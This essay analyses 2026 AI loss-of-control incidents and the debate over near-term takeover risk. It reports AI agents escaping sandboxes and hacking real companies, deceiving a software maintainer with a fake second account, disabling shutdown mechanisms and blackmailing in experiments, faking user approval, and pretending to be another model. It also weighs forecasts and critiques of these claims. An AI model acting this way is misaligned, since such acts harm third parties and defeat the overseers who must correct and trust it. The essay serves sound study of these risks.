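Wildeford's advice makes most sense as preparation for accidents, because it assumes that somebody will be able to respond when containment fails. Soares is worried about extinction, and would not expect a good emergency plan to stop a superhuman system. Hobbhahn's question fits either view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved towards Soares's view. In *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", because the agents had communicated so well and acted so selflessly.

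Loss of control could also happen slowly. In IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that the most dangerous scenario is losing control so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late. On any given day, the process might not look like an accident or a seizure of power.

The summer's events give much more direct reason to expect an accident than a takeover. A small accident has arguably happened already, and a larger one might need only a similar failure in a worse place, such as Booth's examples of a hospital or a power grid. A takeover needs several further conditions, including lasting concealment and agents that resist removal, and nobody has observed those together outside a test. The case for taking a takeover seriously now rests more on the size of the harm and the speed of progress.

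### How soon

Leaders of AI companies now say publicly that time may be short. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown. It warns that development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". According to Casey Newton of Platformer, the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They know the technology well, but Newton points out that outsiders can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing or of trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

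The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, would happen before 2029, and gave figures for it (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Christiano estimates the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

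| Who | What the forecast covers | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Capability: agents able to set up a rogue deployment | Six months from August 2026 | "Likely" |
| Christiano | Capability: superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One year from November 2026 | 1 in 3 |
| Erdil | Capability: an intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
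| Kokotajlo | Capability: the same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Christiano | Lost control: AI takeover | The next year | About 10% |
| Christiano | Lost control: AI takeover, if companies fail to act | Three years | Near 50% |
| Hubinger | Lost control: AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

More than half of these are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. People can keep control of a very capable system if it is aligned, well contained or short of access, and OpenAI lost control of a much weaker one. Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence and a 10% chance of a takeover. If a takeover requires a system of the kind he describes, these figures imply that people would avoid a takeover that year in about 70% of the cases where the system arrived. Erdil and Kokotajlo also separated the question of timing from how well future AI systems would treat people, and they disagreed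 about both. They also disagreed about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

If developers automate the work of individual AI researchers by 2028, as some of their leaders intend, capabilities could rise faster than any past trend suggests. The risk of losing control, however, depends less on how much of the research AI does than on how much of that work no person checks.

The table gives no figure for a contained accident, the outcome with the best evidence behind it. All the figures it does give are personal judgements. Newton notes that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, so his figure isn't a response to the summer's events. In September 2026 Cotra described the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, "to put it generously", and wrote that it is hard to set confident limits on the risk even over months. Companies publish scores on alignment tests,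 but she doubts that anyone can easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

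## The case against treating it as a near-term threat

Many people who have studied the same incidents do not think a serious loss of control is close. Security specialists mostly blame the incidents on careless engineering. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a very capable system has only as much power as people and institutions give it. Others expect people to hand over control gradually, without any single identifiable event, which challenges the usual picture but offers little reassurance.

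### An ordinary security failure

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, disputes that the test environment was sealed. She told Booth that the agents could connect to a service for downloading software, so they already had a link to the outside. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. OpenAI relied on software to contain its agents, and she calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". In an interview quoted in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she said that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of rogue models suits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its products look extremely powerful.

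Other specialists largely agreed. In *'Really embarrassing': SA expert on OpenAI's agent escape* (van Rooyen, 2026), Dominic White of the security company Orange Cyberdefense attributed the breach to embarrassingly basic flaws, not AI brilliance. A practitioner told the technology news site The Stack that OpenAI could have had a person or a separate agent fetch any software the test agents needed and put it where those agents could only read it. He added that hardware that lets data travel in only one direction is standard in high-security tests.

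Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts more weight on monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he objects to treating the summer's incidents as the same. OpenAI's agents escaped containment. Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and Meta's model then exploited a weakness at another company. The UK's AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

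Khlaaf's diagnosis points to sealing the environment and Martin's to live monitoring. Sealing would not have suited AISI, which wanted its agents online, but live monitoring could have helped in every case. However, Martin's explanation fits OpenAI less well than the other organisations, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier compares the agents to genies, which grant a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argues that the goal in the OpenAI test was to satisfy the benchmark, and stealing the answers looked like an easy way to do it. The problem is that people leave most of what they mean unsaid. In an example from Schneier's *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), someone who asks a colleague for coffee does not have to rule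 out buying a coffee plantation or snatching a cup from a stranger.

AISI published the instructions it had given its agents. After reading them, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

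Schneier also thinks the press exaggerates. In September, news organisations reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health agency. The agent had looked for weaknesses and bypassed the site's controls on automated visitors, but Schneier (2026) points out in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* that the file it fetched was already public.

The genie comparison explains a good deal, but it only partly fits the OpenAI case. Schneier writes that the model did not understand the difference between solving the puzzles and stealing the solutions. Yet some of the agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. An agent that knows what people meant and carries on regardless is a harder problem than one that takes words too literally, because clearer instructions would help less.

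Schneier's view is also less reassuring than it first sounds. He thinks human goals are always underspecified, so any capable AI system may behave like a genie. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests and went undetected for years. An AI system asked to design an engine controller might invent the same trick without anybody intending it, and its developers would be pleased with the results. Schneier calls attempts at control futile, including compulsory kill switches and pauses in research, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. In September he wrote that human hackers equipped with AI worry him much more than AI acting on its own. But in an essay posted in November, adapted from an August speech, he describes AI systems that hack without malice as potentially the most destabilising case.

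Archer (2026), writing with Nobel Suhendra, makes a philosophical version of the objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory because it requires an intelligence general enough to cope with the real world but too narrow to notice when its orders have become absurd. They call language models "plot extenders", meaning that they continue the story their instructions began. That may be true, but a model can still break into real computers while continuing a story about doing so, and Archer and Suhendra agree that such systems pose risks.

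### Why a preventable failure still counts

Poor engineering may explain why OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the event was still a loss of control, just as a lorry that rolls downhill because its driver forgot the handbrake is still out of control. None of the main definitions excludes an event because of its cause, and Stix and colleagues explicitly include pure malfunctions.

Khlaaf and Schneier are right that "rogue" can draw attention away from the people responsible, but a company can be responsible for something it does not control. If a dog gets out through an open gate and bites a neighbour, the owner may have to pay even though the dog was out of their control. Martin wants a system of accountability for what agents do, which makes sense whether or not anyone uses the phrase "loss of control".

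The security failure explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why they attacked another company once they got there. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that agents from several developers had taken routes nobody authorised, even though the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this. In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond their instructions although they could have completed the task as intended.

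The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the moves in the Hugging Face attack as familiar and the defences against them as old, but the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the attack the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out.

Basic precautions help only if companies take them. In September, two months after the break-in, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, and the company took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times and misled the public about its safety measures, according to *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*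 (Arntz, 2026). The alleged total depends heavily on what the state counts as a loss of control.

If careless engineering is the whole explanation, incidents should become rarer by the end of 2028 as companies seal and monitor their tests, even though the models will be much stronger. Any that still happen should trace back to a skipped precaution. An escape from a sealed and closely watched environment would count against the objection. So would a rising rate of incidents per test run at companies that had made the repairs. (The raw number could mislead, because companies will run more tests and may search their records harder.)

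This objection is difficult to refute because, in hindsight, investigators can nearly always find something that somebody should have done. For a fair test, an outside assessor would have to judge the environment adequate before the agents started work. It would also help to measure the agents' behaviour. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" for how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. If agents drifted less with each generation, Khlaaf's and Martin's repairs might be enough.

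### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

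Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a difference between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change in the world, which depends on what people connect it to. An AI system might work out drug doses better than any doctor, but it can't alter a prescription until a hospital allows it. The hospital will want trials, its insurer will ask who pays for mistakes, and a regulator may have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of adoption to take decades in many fields. Electric motors took a similar time to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

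Slow adoption also filters out bad systems. One that takes orders too literally will fail at small jobs, so people will be reluctant to trust it with large ones. In the meantime, ordinary safeguards such as least privilege, monitoring and automatic cut-outs limit the damage it can do. If this is right, a system could be capable enough to worry Christiano and still spend years without nearly enough power to take over.

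After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve in one field such as cybersecurity.

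They still see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and changes inside companies so that staff adopt them. They expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. Many AI safety researchers draw the opposite lesson, because they expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make alignment harder and incidents more damaging.

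Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They prefer to identify specific dangers and build defences against each one. They see cyberattacks as the urgent case because agents can carry them out without help.

Some proponents of the *continuity hypothesis*, the idea that AI progresses gradually enough for society to see problems coming, claim that the incidents support it. The behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small.

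The evidence for this is mixed. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its own cases. The known incidents are also a biased sample, since an agent that hid its actions well would not be among them. They show only that some warnings arrive early.

### Adoption inside the developer

Kapoor and Narayanan's concession about development matters a great deal, because an AI company can skip most of the slow steps when it uses its own models. It has no supplier to vet and no contract to negotiate, and its engineers may be able to grant access in an afternoon. Booth noted in July that no law governed the security of internal deployments. The developer also works with its newest model, which nobody knows well yet, whereas a hospital that spends two years approving a model gets one that people have had two years to test.

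Mythos shows how early this can happen. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a version of the model in internal use had gained unauthorised access. The company found out after the model emailed one of its researchers.

Waiting to adopt AI does not fully protect an organisation. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's experimental model, but agents running on it still got into Hugging Face's servers. An agent that can break into computers can gain access that nobody gave it, so its power no longer depends only on what people choose to connect it to. One expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* concluded that what happens inside the leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

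AI agents that controlled a developer's computers would still not control a country, so their fast adoption inside AI companies is a better reason to expect damaging accidents than to expect a takeover.

Institutions may also catch up. Schneier and Raghavan observe that laws, unions, standards and courts eventually shaped earlier technologies, though usually after significant, preventable damage. That history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in the long run, but it is less reassuring about the next few years, and it is reassuring at all only if society can recover from the damage in between.

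If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals, banks and power companies will still let agents do little without approval in late 2028. Unauthorised actions by agents may cause more harm than they do now, but smaller incidents should give warning of larger ones, and control methods should roughly keep pace. A disaster with no smaller precedent would be strong evidence against their view. Their view would also be less plausible if operators of critical services gave new models unsupervised authority within weeks of release.

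The continuity hypothesis could be tested earlier, because Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of setting up a rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. If one then ran undetected inside a developer for months, the hypothesis would be hard to defend. If researchers found only clumsy attempts, and found them quickly, Kapoor and Narayanan's case would be stronger.

### Erosion instead of an event

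In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that loss of control may not require an event, because people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power.

Economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also influence them directly, through means such as votes and purchases. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. People's direct influence then weakens too, because they may have less money to spend, and AI systems may produce more of the information they rely on when they vote. Competition keeps the process going, since an organisation that insists on human decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't.

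Changes in one part of society can also make things worse in others. Companies that depend little on people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to slow the process down. Every step might be legal and popular at the time. Kulveit and colleagues do not think aligning each AI system with its user's wishes would be enough, because users have reasons to keep delegating.

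Work on safety engineering describes a similar decline on a smaller scale. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Nancy Leveson's ideas to AI, presents loss of control more as a process, or even a vicious cycle, than as a single decisive moment.

Bollinger and colleagues describe how loss of control might happen inside one institution. An organisation installs an agent for a legitimate purpose, and it proves useful. Staff then read its work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. Current AI systems are already capable enough for this to happen, so they give it priority over the danger of an agent that escapes and gathers resources. Their evidence is a literature review and 14 interviews, so their account is informed judgement, not a measurement of how often oversight declines.

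The decline can be undramatic. Suppose a company's staff review all of an agent's changes at first, find nothing wrong, and reduce the share they review by a tenth every quarter. After two years they review 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the changes, so a flawed change has a 57% chance of going out without review. No single reduction seems reckless, and nobody could say exactly when the company lost control.

This objection changes which precautions look useful, though it is not a reason to relax. An off switch is little help to people who depend on a system too much to turn it off. If the real problem is dependence, companies and governments need to preserve the ability to do the work without AI, which costs money every year and has no visible result.

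### How erosion can lead to an event

Slow erosion may make sudden failure possible. In the invented company, the broad permission and the hurried approvals were already routine when the faulty update arrived. Erosion can bring an organisation into what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, in which one trigger is enough to cause a sudden failure.

OpenAI's experience only partly fits this pattern. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had never covered the tests, so that gap did not come from oversight weakening over time. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June might reflect growing tolerance of alarming behaviour, or it might have been a simple misjudgement.

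The erosion of human control can also reverse. After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training, and OpenAI invited in outside assessors. Even someone who accepts Kulveit and colleagues' account therefore has a reason to pay attention to small events, which may prompt people to take back some control. Leveson's observation about complacency suggests that this effect will fade unless new rules or habits preserve it.

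The link between erosion and events is weaker for a whole society than for a company. A company's directors can notice the decline and decide to reverse it, and if they don't, the company will probably suffer a visible failure. An economy has nobody in that role and might drift a long way without any single failure that forces people to respond. In that case, planning for a sudden event would miss the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

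If their argument is right, organisations should delegate more to agents and check less over the next two years, with or without a major incident. Staff would review a falling share of what agents do and find it harder to work without them. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that outsiders could track some of this through procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. Outsiders would have to interpret the figures carefully, since people might overrule agents less often simply because the agents make fewer mistakes.

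Drills would give clearer evidence. If companies regularly switched their agents off for a day and kept working, or if reviewers still caught planted errors as often as before, delegation would not be eroding control in the way the argument requires. A sudden and severe loss of control at a company whose oversight had stayed strong would also count against this view, because it would show that such an event can happen without a long decline first.

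## Do AI agents overstep their limits without being told to?

Melanie Mitchell remarked that an AI system asked to hack will hack, which implies that the agents of 2026 mostly did what people told them to. Marius Hobbhahn thinks they repeatedly chose methods that nobody had authorised. Both were talking about the same tests. To decide between their views, we need to know what each agent had permission to do, what it had reason to believe about its surroundings, and whether it could have finished the task without overstepping.

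### The UK institute's cyber test

The test that the UK's AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 is especially useful because AISI published the number of runs as well as what went wrong. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks. Agents running on seven models had to break into a network and solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. It also gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant that none had to escape from its sandbox to get online.

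In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence. If they overstepped in 5% of runs, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

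The main effort lasted more than a day. The agent found an open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge, and submitted a change containing malicious code. When a member of the public warned that the change was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a favourable review. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, including a plan to delay the review so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

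Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That seems right, but the open access and lack of filters don't explain the invented reviewer. AISI had given the agents no instructions about deception. It had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told to avoid it.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt made the task look unsolvable within the rules, and AISI thinks models are more likely to overstep when a task is nearly impossible. But that can't explain every case, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

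The main uncertainty is when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI could not establish this, and the results of its analysis so far are mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it would have seen its deception as a move in a game. The maintainer would have been in just as much danger, but the case would be weaker evidence of how the agent treats people it knows to be real.

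### Tests left online by mistake

According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation and then attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn about a scoring check that OpenAI never ran. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, somebody had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to break out.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run in environments supplied by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Neither company realised that this was false. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information it had to find.

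In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke into it in four runs. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the real company must be part of the exercise, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

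In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. Anthropic considers it less than ideal that the model went this far, whatever the model believed.

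In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the system was real and not part of the challenge, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the third incident and arguably for the second, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. The open connection explains how the model reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, which would be encouraging if the pattern held. However, the models had different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident.

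Much less is publicly known about the Meta case. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. According to Infosecurity's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts.

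| Developer of the model | How the agents got online | What they did once a target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | Broke out of isolation | Most carried on; a few refused |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI's test) | AISI allowed it | Carried on, but may not have believed it was real |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Connected by mistake | Carried on in all four runs |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Connected by mistake | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
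| Anthropic, research model | Connected by mistake | Stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Connected by mistake | Unknown in early August |

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed two further tests in which a model's activity had gone beyond the test environment, and Irregular also ran one of these. The same contractor therefore appears in cases from three developers, so the opportunities to overstep were less independent than a list of company names suggests. The models' behaviour when given those opportunities is better evidence of a common tendency, because each company trains its own models.

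None of these disclosures gives a usable rate. Agents reached outside systems in about 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, a share roughly 1,900 times as high. Differences between the agents surely don't explain a gap that large, especially as Mythos 5 appears in both sets. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of those probably gave it no reason to look beyond the test. Settling the argument would require knowing how often an agent oversteps when it has both the opportunity and a reason to.

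### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. Each model worked through a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it was notified that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It had been asked to allow this, but some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems.

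An expanded version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials of 13 models. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with shutdown, some models did so in up to 97% of trials. Others rarely or never did, and the rates varied greatly with the instruction's wording and position in the prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority even over unfinished work, the models they tested complied. On this view, the original result arose largely because models guessed wrongly which instruction mattered more. This explanation is less sinister, but instructions in real workplaces often conflict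 in the same way.

The best-known experiment on goal conflict is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model had a goal that the company was abandoning. It then read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

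Lynch and colleagues said they had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options and knew of no such case in real use. They also checked whether the models were just playing a role. When Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded it was a test. This is only moderate evidence against role-playing as the full explanation, because the model sorted the runs itself and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

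Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude why* (2026), reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. That is real progress on blackmail, but it evidently didn't guarantee restraint in a hacking exercise, where attacking is the assigned job and the model has to notice that one target is out of bounds. Opus 4.7, a later model than Haiku 4.5, kept attacking a company that it had recognised as real.

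In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate faults in its own product, so it is reasonable to believe that the tests found a problem. Outsiders cannot tell from the decision how often the model overstepped or what provoked it.

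### How far the incidents answer the critics

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at AISI, criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits too readily, and never settled what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in work on AI scheming, where researchers wrote contrived prompts that steered models towards misbehaviour and then described the results in terms of wants and intentions.

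In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) raise further objections to experimental evidence. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An experiment may show that a model can scheme when prompted but not that it tends to, and no experiment measures how common scheming is in practice.

In the 2026 incidents, the behaviour appeared while the testers were measuring something else, which is a fairly good response to the complaint about contrived prompts. Nobody at AISI wrote a prompt to see whether Mythos 5 would invent a reviewer, and nobody at Anthropic wanted it to publish malware. Still, all of these were hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and several contained tasks that the agent could not complete honestly. The tests were less artificial than a story about an affair, but still very different from using an agent to process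 invoices.

The complaint about intention still stands. AISI writes of "goal-directed deception" but admits that it doesn't know what the agent believed. For oversight, it may be enough to describe the behaviour. An agent controlled two accounts, presented them as two people, and timed their messages to look unconnected. A reviewer who trusted those messages would have been misled whether or not the agent had anything that could be called an intention. Intention matters more for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that confuses tests with reality and one that doesn't care about the difference may behave alike in a case like July's but quite differently in a hospital.

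The incidents also lack the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. AISI could repeat its challenge with solvable and unsolvable versions, and with and without an instruction to leave outsiders alone. In OpenAI's later experiments, its usual product set-up sharply reduced attacks on infrastructure, which suggests that such conditions matter a great deal. This result is also some of the best evidence for Mitchell's side, because a tendency that varies so much with the set-up comes partly from the set-up.

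### Reports from ordinary use

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has tried to find out what happens outside tests. With funding from AISI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts with a screenshot or transcript of an AI system misbehaving. They collected about 3.4 million posts. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. The researchers then merged duplicates, which left 698 separate cases from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

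Two people rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the agreement between the two people was 0.70, and the agreement between the model's scores and their combined judgement was 0.77. The automated scores are therefore about as consistent as a person's, though this check is limited to what a person can tell from a screenshot.

The label "scheming-related" covers open disobedience as well as concealment, so not all 698 cases are schemes. Most of them, 516, received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and one scored 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

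In another case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. A second agent wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the approval. A third was asked to start a different AI model, failed to do so, and spent seven hours pretending to be that model.

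These agents were doing real work, so the objection about contrived tests does not apply, but the evidence about each case is weaker. People can fake or misread a screenshot, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that nobody can sharply distinguish an agent that follows instructions badly from one that is pursuing something else. They found that most of the harm was minor or easy to undo, and that the more severe harms were the hardest to attribute to scheming.

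One case inside a company is better documented. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that in March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent overstepped in a small way, by posting its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this gave engineers access for almost two hours to sensitive data they were not cleared to see.

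### How much of the rise is real

Monthly cases in CLTR's count rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, or 4.9 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of posts that passed the first filter, which rose 1.7 times, and with general complaints about AI, which rose 1.3 times. The growth splits roughly into two factors:

4.9 ≈ 1.7 × 2.9

The first factor is that more people posted about suspicious behaviour. The second, which is harder to interpret, is that a larger share of those posts contained good evidence. Several new agents came out during those months, including OpenClaw, a free framework that many people connected to their own email and files. If users gave agents about three times as much work, the number of cases would have roughly tripled without any model becoming more likely to overstep on a given task. Users may also have become better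 at capturing evidence. Only the AI companies know how many tasks agents carried out, and nobody can separate these explanations without that number. Wider use probably accounts for much of the rise, but this is a guess.

CLTR's update of 28 August made headlines by reporting another jump in cases. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives 306 cases in July, up from 158 in June. The rise looks less dramatic beside the earlier study, which counted 319 cases in the 32 days to 12 March. That was 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 in July. On these figures, the count fell in the spring and returned to about its earlier level in July. Had the earlier growth continued, July would have brought roughly 2,000 cases.

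Even that comparison may not be sound. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that CLTR called the latest two months the highest on record, which doesn't fit a June total of 158 unless CLTR has changed how it counts. InternetUA also reports CLTR's caution that the figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to report problems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the publicity could easily have made users more willing to post. The update suggests that a growing share of cases had serious consequences, which would matter more than the total if it held up.

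The companies' own records should eventually be more informative. In late September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That is far more than CLTR counted, but as with CLTR's figure, nobody can calculate a rate from it until the number of tasks is published.

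### Finishing a task and seeking power

AI agents do overstep their limits without being told to, and there is now strong evidence of this from several developers' models, both in tests and in ordinary work. In nearly every case where the reason is reasonably clear, the agent was trying to finish its task. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and AISI's were trying to solve a challenge. Anthropic saw no evidence in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

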